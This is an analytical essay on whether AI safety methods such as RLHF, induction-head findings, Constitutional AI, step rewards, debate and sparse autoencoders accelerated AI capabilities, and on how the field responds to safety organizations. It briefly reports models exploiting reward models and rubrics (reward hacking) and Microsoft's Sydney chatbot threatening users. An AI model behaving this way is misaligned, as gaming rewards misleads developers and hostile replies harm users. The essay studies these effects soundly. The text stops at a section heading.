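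Christiano mainly replied that Habryka had misread ChatGPT's success. He thought the important differences were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and had made it easy for them to try. In his view, people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and with ChatGPT they suddenly did. He thought the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had used supervised learning on good dialogues instead, and that the public would have caught up eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

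Habryka and Christiano disagreed more about the causes than about the amounts. Habryka explained that he meant $10 billion out of a worldwide total of perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at companies like Google. Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2–5%, and they then compared estimates of how much sooner powerful AI might arrive.

| Whose estimate | What it covers | How much sooner |
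|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly toward building very powerful AI than most AI spending does. If RLHF accounted for half of ChatGPT's effect, his figure implies four to eight weeks for RLHF, before allowing for the possibility that others would have developed it later. That is still far more than Christiano's few days. All of these numbers are guesses that neither man could check.

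### How much did the reinforcement learning add?

Ouyang and colleagues' comparison partly supports Habryka. Contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to a supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time (50% would mean no difference). But the supervised model was fine-tuned only on written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and a company without RLHF could have done more than that.

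According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on the model's own highly rated answers. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used full RLHF and came out the same week as ChatGPT. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested "real but modest" gains from one to the other. Another participant in the discussion, who used OpenAI's models most days, had noticed a big improvement when text-davinci-002 replaced the base model and a much less clear one afterward. But a third had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was plainly better on the day it came out. The models may have differed in other ways that OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

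Schulman's testimony is probably the best available. He led the work, and because he had spent his career on reinforcement learning, he had little reason to play down its role. Patel asked whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said one round of training on human-written text would not have been enough. With several rounds, in which people edited the model's answers and trained it on the corrected versions, "you could have gotten pretty close", though it would have been difficult.

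This mostly supports Christiano's view that a company could have built a similar product without reinforcement learning. But having people repeatedly correct a model's answers is also training on human feedback. So is fine-tuning on the answers raters liked best, which some participants in the discussion would have counted as reinforcement learning. If Habryka's claim is about PPO and reward models, the evidence is against it. It is more plausible as a claim about OpenAI's whole program of collecting human judgments and training on them.

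Schulman also agreed with Christiano about why ChatGPT caught on. He told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that he thought it was "just because it was easier to use" than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps because it made things up slightly less. Thirty or forty friends and relatives of the staff had tested it beforehand, and "no one really raved about it". This suggests that RLHF had not produced an obvious leap in quality, though the testers may have known more about language models than the public did.

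Habryka returned to the argument after Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in early 2023. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for threatening and insulting users. An outside commentator, Gwern Branwen, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka thought that, if so, RLHF was the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself far more than text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF.

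RLHF may well have made models less likely to embarrass the companies that sold them, but Schulman's interview with Patel gives another reason to doubt that Sydney shows how much. OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 also sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs", even though they were trained with the reinforcement-learning methods OpenAI had developed for its instruction-following models. Schulman thought conversational training data made sensible behavior easier to get, because raters had a clear idea of how a helpful assistant should act but only a vague idea of what it meant to complete a text helpfully.

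### What rival labs were doing

Habryka also argued that capabilities labs had plenty of time to develop RLHF and didn't. By his count, 1.5 years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and in that time only Anthropic set up its own RLHF system. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which makes his argument stronger.

He did overlook DeepMind, which in September 2022 described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with human feedback. But DeepMind researchers had helped write the 2017 paper, and Irving had moved there from OpenAI. Sparrow therefore doesn't meet Habryka's request for examples from organizations with no such connection to the original researchers.

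Academic research provides better evidence of an independent route. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it to train summarization systems by reinforcement learning. They worked at universities in Germany and Israel, and their paper appeared the same month as the one by Ziegler and colleagues. Their stated reason for the work was that ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, was a poor guide to quality, not that they were concerned about AI risk. People did not consider more than half of the summaries that ROUGE rated as good to be good. Their review of related work cites research on inverse reinforcement learning and machine translation, but not the 2017 paper.

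This looks like what Merton called a multiple, a discovery made independently by more than one group. Both groups relied on pretrained language models, which had recently become much better. Böhm and colleagues got their best reward model with Google's BERT, and OpenAI used GPT-2 after Christiano's attempt with an older kind of network had achieved little. Other researchers had already used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems. In one such project, Jaques and colleagues penalized drift from the original model, an idea that Ziegler and colleagues borrowed. So by 2019 people outside AI safety had most of the pieces of RLHF and a practical reason to combine them.

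What they lacked was scale. OpenAI's summarization work soon used tens of thousands of comparisons and models with billions of parameters, and it had staff who worked closely with the raters. A university group could not easily have matched this. Google could have, but it took other approaches. Schulman mentioned its chatbots Meena and LaMDA, which he described as good at conversation but more suited to entertainment than to practical work. Google researchers had also developed FLAN, which taught models to follow instructions by fine-tuning them on a large collection of academic language tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the FLAN data, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the result 78% of the time. (The requests came from OpenAI's own customers, many of whom wanted help with writing, which is far from what the academic datasets cover.)

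Capabilities researchers were already trying to build models that followed instructions and held conversations. They would probably have adopted human feedback too, since it worked and parts of the method were already in use, but nobody unconnected with the original researchers seems to have been close to using it at scale in 2022. The safety team may have been a year or more ahead on RLHF itself. That doesn't mean its work brought AI forward by a year, because companies could have gotten much of the benefit from cruder methods in the meantime.

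### Did others copy the safety team or the product?

Schulman is the clearest example of a capabilities researcher following the safety team. He told Manke that OpenAI's safety team had worked on the 2017 paper and followed it with the summarization research. GPT-3 finished training around then, and he "decided to jump on the bandwagon" because he saw the potential of the whole research direction.

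Schulman could judge the work for himself, although the phrase sounds like following the crowd. He was a leading expert who could read the results, talk to the people who had produced them and look at the models. By then the safety team had published evidence that feedback could make a small model better than one ten times its size. Schulman also told Patel that GPT-3 led him to move his own team to language models. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that Schulman would have done something equally good without the safety team's work. Habryka doubted it, because he believed Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had warned him about the commercial effects. Schulman's own account does not show which of them was right.

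The 2017 paper influenced researchers outside OpenAI well before ChatGPT. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, uses the paper's framework. The method came with good results and formulas ready to implement, so these researchers' interest in it shows little about the effect of OpenAI's name.

Companies reacted much more strongly to ChatGPT than to the research behind it. OpenAI announced in January 2022 that customers were already using InstructGPT, and the full paper came out in March. By then, any rival could have learned that a respected team considered RLHF promising, and that raters preferred a small model trained with it to one more than a hundred times larger. Rivals rushed to follow only after ChatGPT attracted huge numbers of users. Some may have started earlier in private, since hiring raters and building the software takes months, but the order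 of events suggests that most were responding to ChatGPT's success. Fear of a rival's product would have been just as strong a motive if OpenAI's product team had invented RLHF.

The case solidly supports only parts of the claim. Capabilities researchers noticed the safety team's work on RLHF, and companies adopted the method in their most important products. RLHF also made AI more useful and helped bring in investment, although ChatGPT's free and simple interface may have done more. Companies probably adopted RLHF earlier than they would have otherwise, but nobody has measured how much earlier. The evidence is weakest for the most relevant part of the claim, that people tried RLHF *because* a safety organization had shown interest in it. They also had strong results to go on at each stage, and eventually a hit product.

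RLHF is also an unusual test because the same company did the safety research and sold the product. OpenAI's product staff could learn about the method directly from the researchers, some of whom moved onto the product, instead of inferring it from a paper or a job advertisement. OpenAI could have built ChatGPT even if its safety team had published nothing. The method then reached other labs partly because researchers changed jobs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who helped write the 2017 paper, co-founded Anthropic, and Irving took his experience to DeepMind. A nonprofit that announces an interest in an old technique has no product team to hand it to, and far fewer former colleagues at the companies that might use it.

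## Which other safety methods were taken up for capabilities?

Besides RLHF, people who worry about capabilities externalities cite interpretability research, Constitutional AI, rewards for each step of reasoning, and debate between models. Five checks help to judge each case:

- whether the method was known before the safety work
- whether the first prominent work had a safety motive
- whether later users credit that work
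- whether there was another route to the same result
- whether the method made AI more capable

### Induction heads and the recall test

Language models can pick up patterns from the text in front of them without further training, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, proposed an explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An attention head is a component that lets a model use information from earlier words. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely the next time "Ada" appears.

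Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads formed just as in-context learning sharply improved. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. They hoped that reverse-engineering models would help people fix safety problems and anticipate new ones.

The capabilities researchers who used this work wanted a more efficient alternative to the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. A Transformer's attention layers compare each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation in those layers. State space models instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so they need less computation for long texts, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language.

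In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), a group mostly at Stanford, tried to find out why by giving small models two artificial tests. In the induction-head test, the model had to recall which token came after a special marker. In the associative recall test, it was given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and had to answer "2". They chose these tests partly because Olsson and colleagues had argued that such skills explain most in-context learning. Attention scored 100% on both tests. Two existing state space models scored 36% and 7% on the induction-head test, and 86% and 78% on associative recall.

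They then designed a new layer, H3, to pass the tests. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023) explain in their blog post *H3* that a model needs to remember tokens across the whole text and compare the current one with earlier ones. One part of H3 stores the most recent tokens, another carries information further, and the layer multiplies signals together to make the comparison. H3 passed both tests almost perfectly. It also did much better than the two older models on ordinary web text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 21.0, against 24.0 for the better of the two and 20.6 for a Transformer. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these designs, credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap with Transformers.

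Two better-known designs followed within a year. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) described its design tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. Its 335-million-parameter model matched a Transformer while using 20% less training compute. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) named induction heads as one of two tasks that motivated its design, which selects which tokens to remember based on their content. A small Mamba model trained on 256-token sequences solved the induction task perfectly at a million tokens. No other method tested got beyond twice its training length.

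So later users credit Anthropic's work, but the recall test was much older. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016) tested networks on retrieving the value paired with a key, and in *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trace the skill to research from 1969. They also say that designers adopted the test because earlier work, including Anthropic's, had linked it to in-context learning.

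This case fits the claim better than RLHF does. Anthropic, a safety organization, drew attention to an old task, and nine months later capabilities researchers were designing models around it. The finding was well known by then, since Quanta Magazine (2022) had explained induction heads to general readers that April. But Anthropic had also published evidence that skill at the task mattered. Fu and colleagues cite that argument, and their paper doesn't show whether they would have ignored it from an unknown group.

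Researchers could have reached the same designs by other routes. Mamba's second motivating task, selective copying, came from older research on memory in neural networks. An earlier state space layer scored 18% on it, and letting the layer select what to remember raised the score to 97%, so this task alone was reason to make the same change. Gu and Dao also show that their mechanism generalizes the gates in older recurrent networks. Designers had mostly avoided selection because it ruled out the fast computation they relied on. Gu and Dao got around this with an algorithm that makes better use of a graphics chip's memory, and the research on induction heads didn't help with that.

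The early tests also misled designers. Arora and colleagues trained 17 language models and found that designs like H3 and Hyena, which had passed the recall tests, still trailed Transformers on real text. On average, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that required recall. A Transformer with 70 million parameters did better on those tokens than a Hyena model twenty times its size. Arora and colleagues therefore built a harder test with many queries per text. They found the weakness by measuring errors on real text. Someone could have done that without Anthropic's work, but that work had suggested where to look.

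One comparison in the H3 paper suggests that the tests mattered less for designs that keep some attention. Adding two attention layers to H3 lowered its perplexity from 21.0 to 19.6, while adding attention to the older model lowered its perplexity from 24.0 to 19.8. This reduced H3's advantage from 3.0 points to 0.2.

The credits also come from a small group of researchers. Tri Dao co-wrote the H3, Hyena and Mamba papers, and Christopher Ré co-wrote the H3, Hyena and recall gap papers. The three architectures are therefore weaker evidence of wide influence than three architectures from unconnected teams would be.

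Still, this line of work clearly improved capabilities. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) turned recall and similar tests into a procedure for screening designs in minutes. They trained more than 500 language models to check it, and their best designs had up to 20% lower perplexity than leading alternatives for the same compute. Researchers still use the many-query test. *MDN* (2026) calls it highly predictive of language-modeling performance, and *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) uses it to compare how quickly different designs learn to recall.

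Large models also use Mamba's descendants. The chipmaker Nvidia builds its Nemotron models mainly from Mamba-2 layers and layers that send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, with only a few attention layers. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), one Nemotron model generates text 3.3 times as fast as a Qwen model of similar size. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter version with five times the throughput of other leading open models and similar accuracy. These figures compare whole systems that include several other speed improvements, so Mamba accounts for only part of the gain. Anthropic's finding was also only one of the contributions to Mamba.

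### Has interpretability had any capabilities externality?

Some safety researchers hold that interpretability has had almost no effect on capabilities. They challenge critics to name one leading advance that it decisively influenced. A common reply is that better tools for understanding models must help people build them, but these researchers argue that this is a prediction, which the record so far doesn't support.

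H3, Hyena and Mamba are the best answer to the objection that designs inspired by interpretability will never matter at scale. Their designers named interpretability as an inspiration, and the resulting layers now run in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The objection is no longer plausible, although outsiders can't tell whether the strongest models use anything similar.

It is harder to show that Anthropic's work contributed "decisively". Researchers tested models on toy tasks long before Anthropic existed, and Mamba's designers had a second task that led to the same mechanism. They took from Anthropic the idea that a particular simple skill mattered, but not its measure of in-context learning, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. The idea probably saved them some searching, as we would expect from Bostrom's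 argument about attention hazards.

Interpretability's externality therefore looks real but modest. The case also concerns a single finding, and says little about the rest of the field.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a two-stage method for training a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022).

1. A model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model to imitate the rewritten answers.
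2. The new model writes pairs of answers, and an AI model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. A preference model learns from these choices and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, much as in RLHF.

Roughly ten principles replaced human labels of harmlessness, though people still judged helpfulness. In comparisons, crowdworkers rated the resulting models at least as highly as models trained on human harmlessness labels.

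Bai and colleagues mainly wanted to improve safety by having AI help supervise other AI, because people may struggle to judge systems that outperform them. They also had practical reasons that any developer would share. Their previous assistant had often dodged difficult questions, and collecting new human labels every time they changed the objective slowed them down. They also warned that their methods would make it easier to train harmful systems.

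Parts of Constitutional AI were already known. Bai and colleagues call some earlier work on self-critique "very similar" to their first stage. But Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, credit them with introducing reinforcement learning from AI feedback, so the method is mostly a safety team's invention. Its spread is some evidence about capabilities externalities, but little evidence about what happens when a safety organization shows interest in somebody else's method.

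Constitutional AI, which trains models with AI feedback, spread to other companies. Lee and colleagues, mostly at Google, found that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summarization and dialogue. It could improve a model even when the AI judge was no larger than the model being trained. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says DeepSeek used "the constitutional AI approach" for tasks whose answers software couldn't easily check, with the model's own votes as feedback. DeepSeek reported significantly better results on subjective evaluations, and said it was looking for other reward methods to "consistently advance the model capabilities in general scenarios".

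DeepSeek's report is unusually good evidence on two of the checks, because a capabilities developer names a safety organization's method and explains what it gained from it. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's endorsement mattered, because the method's savings would have attracted developers whoever had published it first. Human labels are expensive, and every developer using RLHF had a reason to replace them once models could judge text reasonably well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls Constitutional AI an influential example of AI feedback and says the approach can match human feedback on some tasks at much lower cost.

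AI judges now also score answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as "mentions the main side effects". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a later use of the same AI-judging methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. Some of the apparent gains may not be real, though. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports cases where judges using the rubric preferred the trained model while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model had improved mainly on criteria such as completeness, and the rubric had missed other faults.

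### Rewards for each step

When a model solves a mathematics problem, developers can reward it for a correct final answer or for each correct step. Step rewards appeal to safety researchers because a model can reach the right answer through reasoning nobody would approve of. In 2022, DeepMind researchers compared the two approaches on school mathematics problems. Both produced similar rates of correct answers, but getting the reasoning right required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated that feedback.

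OpenAI made step rewards prominent in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Contractors labeled about 800,000 reasoning steps, and these labels were used to train a reward model. When used to pick the best of many attempted solutions, the model picked a correct one for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. OpenAI presented this as progress in mathematical reasoning and as an alignment benefit, since the method rewards reasoning that people endorse. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an essay addressed partly to capabilities researchers, lists step rewards among the projects that serve both capabilities and alignment.

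Capabilities researchers tried step rewards. A group from Peking University and DeepSeek cited both earlier studies and automated the step labels, rating each step by how often it led to a correct answer. In its 2024 paper introducing GRPO, DeepSeek found that step rewards did somewhat better than final-answer rewards.

A year later, the company's report on DeepSeek-R1 listed step rewards under unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek had found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and models learned to exploit the reward model. Rewards for correct answers and proper formatting worked better. Trained with only these rewards, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from about 16% to 71% on a difficult mathematics competition.

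DeepSeek's experience fits the idea that a signal can influence what a team tests, while the team decides what to keep based on its own results. The company stopped using step rewards for its main training despite OpenAI's prominent support for them. If that support led DeepSeek to try them, the company may have lost time as a result. But DeepSeek also reported that step-level reward models could help rank finished answers, and other developers may use them in undisclosed ways.

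### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. They hoped that a person who couldn't find the right answer alone could still spot the better argument, because exposing a lie is easier than keeping it up. In a small experiment, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw only six. The judge's accuracy was 59% when the pixels were random and 89% when the debating programs chose them. Bai and colleagues later cited debate as one of several proposals for supervising advanced AI.

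Five years later, Yilun Du and colleagues at MIT and Google used a method they also called debate to raise accuracy. Several copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers, and revised their own. Accuracy on school mathematics problems went from 77% for one copy to 85% for the group.

Du and colleagues cite the 2018 proposal as similar work, but their method has no human judge, and the copies of the model try to agree rather than win. They also drew on Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind consists of many simple agents. The citation shows that the two methods are similar, but it is weak evidence that the safety proposal led to the later work.

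Simpler methods achieve much the same result as debate. Google researchers showed in 2022 that a model becomes more accurate if it answers a question many times and takes the most common answer. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi and colleagues found that such voting accounted for most of the gains attributed to debate among models. The exchange of arguments, which is the part that matters for safety, added little to accuracy.

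### When a safety test becomes a target

The recall test influenced architecture because designers could aim at it. Benchmarks from safety organizations could work the same way.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2020, when GPT-3 answered 44% of the questions correctly. Companies came to use it as one of the main measures for comparing their models. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in 2023, it reported a score of 90% and described it as the first to exceed human experts. Developers still use versions of a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for instance, reports that extra training on Indian languages raised a model's score on translated questions from 52% to 57%.

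MMLU was therefore a development target, but it is a poor example of a safety test becoming one. Although Hendrycks later helped found the Center for AI Safety, the MMLU paper presents the exam mainly as a measure of what models learn in training. Companies already competed on other tests and would have continued to do so without MMLU. A better exam may have helped them notice weaknesses sooner, but nobody has shown how much it sped up their progress.

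The nonprofit METR has a clearer safety purpose. In 2025 it introduced the time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. If h is one hour and k is 1, it has a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. METR found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

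METR's time-horizon measure, which was meant to warn about dangerous autonomy, drew attention from both developers and investors. OpenAI included METR's estimate for GPT-5, a little over two hours, in that model's safety documentation. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia cited the doubling trend to argue for investing in agents that can work for long periods.

This shows that METR's time horizon measure got attention, but not that it changed what developers built. Developers had their own reasons to want AI that can finish long tasks. Nvidia, for example, explains its work on Nemotron 3.5 by saying that applications are moving toward agents that write code and use tools over long periods. METR also keeps many of its tasks private, which makes it harder to train a model specifically for them. The strongest argument against the measure is that it may have attracted money to AI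 in general. That is closer to the claim that warnings about AI attract people to building it.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues found that scores on tests of human preference track general capabilities closely, as do scores on several tests with a more obvious connection to safety. These safety tests include TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgment. By contrast, scores for social bias had little relation to capabilities, and more capable models did worse on a test that penalizes knowledge useful for making weapons.

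Ren and colleagues worried mainly that companies could present ordinary capabilities progress as safety progress. Their correlations show where someone could build a more capable model to improve a safety score, but not that anyone has. A safety team rewarded for its TruthfulQA score has much more reason to do capabilities research than a team rewarded for reducing bias. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how closely a new safety test tracks capabilities, and favor tests that don't track them closely.

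### The methods that stayed in the literature

Lists of cases like these exaggerate how often safety work helps capabilities, because people rarely write about safety methods that nobody took up. If capabilities researchers adopted four of 200 published safety methods, an essay about those four would make adoption look common, even though the rate was 2%.

Several well-known safety proposals have had little visible use in commercial models:

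- In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong described "safely interruptible" agents. They changed how an agent learns so that being switched off doesn't teach it to avoid the switch.
- In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalizing an agent for side effects that it can't undo, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room.
- Debate in its original form, with a human judge choosing between two opponents, remains mostly a research subject, even though the looser version that raises accuracy attracted many followers.

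The first two methods limit how an agent pursues its goal, so they offer little to someone who only wants a higher score. As with anomaly detection, lack of overlap with capabilities is probably a better explanation than lack of attention for why they weren't taken up.

Publication bias also affects the successful cases. Designers who built an architecture around the recall test and got a worse language model had less reason to publish, so the papers that credit Anthropic's finding are mostly the ones where it helped.

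The table applies the five checks to each method and test.

| Method or test | Known before? | Safety motive in first prominent work? | Do later users credit it? | Another route? | More capable AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall tests linked to induction heads | Yes, for decades | Yes, for Anthropic's 2022 work | Yes, in the H3, Hyena and Mamba papers | Yes: older copying tasks, errors on real text | Yes, but Anthropic's share is unclear |
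| Constitutional AI | Partly: self-critique | Yes, with practical motives too | Yes, at Google and DeepSeek | Likely, since human labels are costly | Yes, on tasks software can't check |
| Rewards for each step | Yes | Partly | Yes, in work on automated labels | Yes: final-answer rewards, which worked better | Somewhat, mainly for choosing among answers |
| Debate between models | Not in this form | Yes | Only as similar work | Yes: majority voting | Slightly |
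| MMLU | Similar exams existed | Not mainly | Yes | Yes: other benchmarks | Unproven |
| METR's time horizon | Partly | Yes | Yes, by developers and investors | Yes: demand for long-running agents | Unproven |

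## Does the field follow when safety organizations recommend or drop a method?

An organization's preference is easier to study when the organization states it. In 2025, a safety team at Google DeepMind announced that it was lowering the priority of sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting AI models that the team had worked on heavily. A few months later, researchers from most of the leading labs asked AI developers to keep models' reasoning readable.

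### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because the model encodes more concepts than it has numbers, so the same number may rise for several unrelated reasons. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts the list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Ideally, each nonzero entry, or feature, corresponds to one concept, such as legal language or the city of Paris.

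*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual setup. The network turns the activations h into a sparse code z, then tries to rebuild the activations from that code, which gives an approximation ĥ. A common version of the training objective is

loss = Σ(h − ĥ)² + λ × Σ|z|

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes active features by λ times their total strength. Suppose λ is 0.1 and one feature with a strength of 3 leaves an error of 0.20. The penalty is 0.30, so the total loss is 0.50. Adding a second feature with a strength of 1 would cut the error to 0.15 but raise the penalty to 0.40. Because the total loss would rise to 0.55, training leaves the second feature off.

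Sparse autoencoders are much older than today's language models. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) traces them to studies from 2011 and 2014 that found features such as edges in images. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wrote about using them to separate a neural network's overlapping concepts, in a post that *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) came out in September, a month before Anthropic's first paper on the method, which studied a very small model. Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, in May 2024.

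Sparse autoencoders were therefore a known method when Anthropic adopted them. But Anthropic may have influenced even the earlier work. One long-term goal of the September 2023 paper was to list all of a model's features and so guarantee that the model won't behave dangerously. That goal came from Anthropic's research of the previous year.

### Who followed Anthropic?

Other researchers responded quickly to Anthropic's work. Neel Nanda published an open-source replication the same month, according to *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, a list of forum posts on the subject. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features, followed in March 2024. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. The team said Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired its own, but it was referring to the format, not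 the choice of method.

Published paper counts cover all of mechanistic interpretability, not just sparse autoencoders. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 3 publications with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used different data and counted 100 papers at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before.

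The Web of Science figures don't show that Anthropic's papers made the field grow faster. Publications tripled between 2022 and 2023, too early for a paper from October 2023 to have had much effect, and then grew slightly more slowly. But the numbers are very small, and 2022 isn't a clean baseline, since Anthropic had already drawn attention to interpretability with its work on induction heads. *Topical Phase Transitions* attributes the growth to the spread of large language models, which gave people more reason to understand them. The spread of these models would have increased interest whatever Anthropic did.

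The early followers came mostly from a small community of safety researchers. Anthropic (2024) estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time jobs, and its own team had 17 people. So about a third of the field worked for Anthropic, whose influence on the field is in question.

Academics followed in larger numbers. By October 2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to help write radiology reports, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* appeared in March 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites attempts to make document search easier to interpret and control.

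Capabilities researchers show much less sign of following. In 2025 one group used a sparse autoencoder to help transfer reasoning ability to models with 1.5 billion parameters, but such uses seem rare. A tool that describes what a model is doing doesn't in itself make the model better, so we expect capabilities researchers to be less interested in it than in a new training method.

Researchers who took up the method later had published results to respond to, and they could try it with few resources. The September 2023 paper reported that training a sparse autoencoder took orders of magnitude less computing power than training the original model, and needed no labeled data. Academics could also publish small improvements, because they could measure whether a new version rebuilt the activations more accurately with fewer features.

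Anthropic's name may have mattered too. Names mattered most for the IETF proposals that readers had examined least closely, and participants in the urn experiment copied others most when the evidence was mixed. Interpretability researchers in 2023 were in a similar position, with intriguing examples but no agreed test of whether the method worked. As DeepMind's team later pointed out, nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers couldn't check directly whether the method had found them.

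### When DeepMind's team stepped back

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team reported a practical test of how well classifiers could recognize harmful user requests, including kinds that weren't in the training data. They compared classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it could fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

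The team said it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and speculated that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but it did not tell everyone to stop. It planned to keep using SAEs as a tool, partly because they had helped it find flaws in its own data, and it thought further research into their limitations was worthwhile.

The team also said that its own results would not have been enough to make it change direction. Several other recent studies had found that sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler methods. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a write-up of one of these studies, says that promising results repeatedly misled the researchers until they tried a stronger baseline, and adds that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Two members of DeepMind's team had also worked on that study. Someone who gave up on sparse autoencoders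 in 2025 might have been following DeepMind or responding to the same papers.

Opinion of sparse autoencoders did change. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga recalls great excitement among interpretability researchers in 2023 and especially 2024, followed by conversations with people who said the method didn't work. agarriga calls this an overcorrection, which suggests that some people rejected the method more strongly than DeepMind did in its fairly qualified statement.

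But research continued. A few months later, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* argued for the method as a way to find concepts that researchers hadn't thought to look for. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* built on it in March 2026. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, applied it to a reinforcement-learning system, where few people had tried it. Without a yearly count of papers on sparse autoencoders, it is impossible to say whether the total rose or fell after DeepMind's announcement.

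Some of this later work did what DeepMind's team had asked for. The October 2026 survey, for example, critically examines whether the features are real, interpretable and useful. By then the method also had software, websites and ready-made autoencoders, including DeepMind's own Gemma Scope. This persistence fits Arthur's model of shared tools better than a pure informational cascade, which should have broken more easily. A simpler explanation is that many researchers still found the method useful for exploring models, a use that DeepMind's test hadn't ruled out.

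### The appeal to keep reasoning readable

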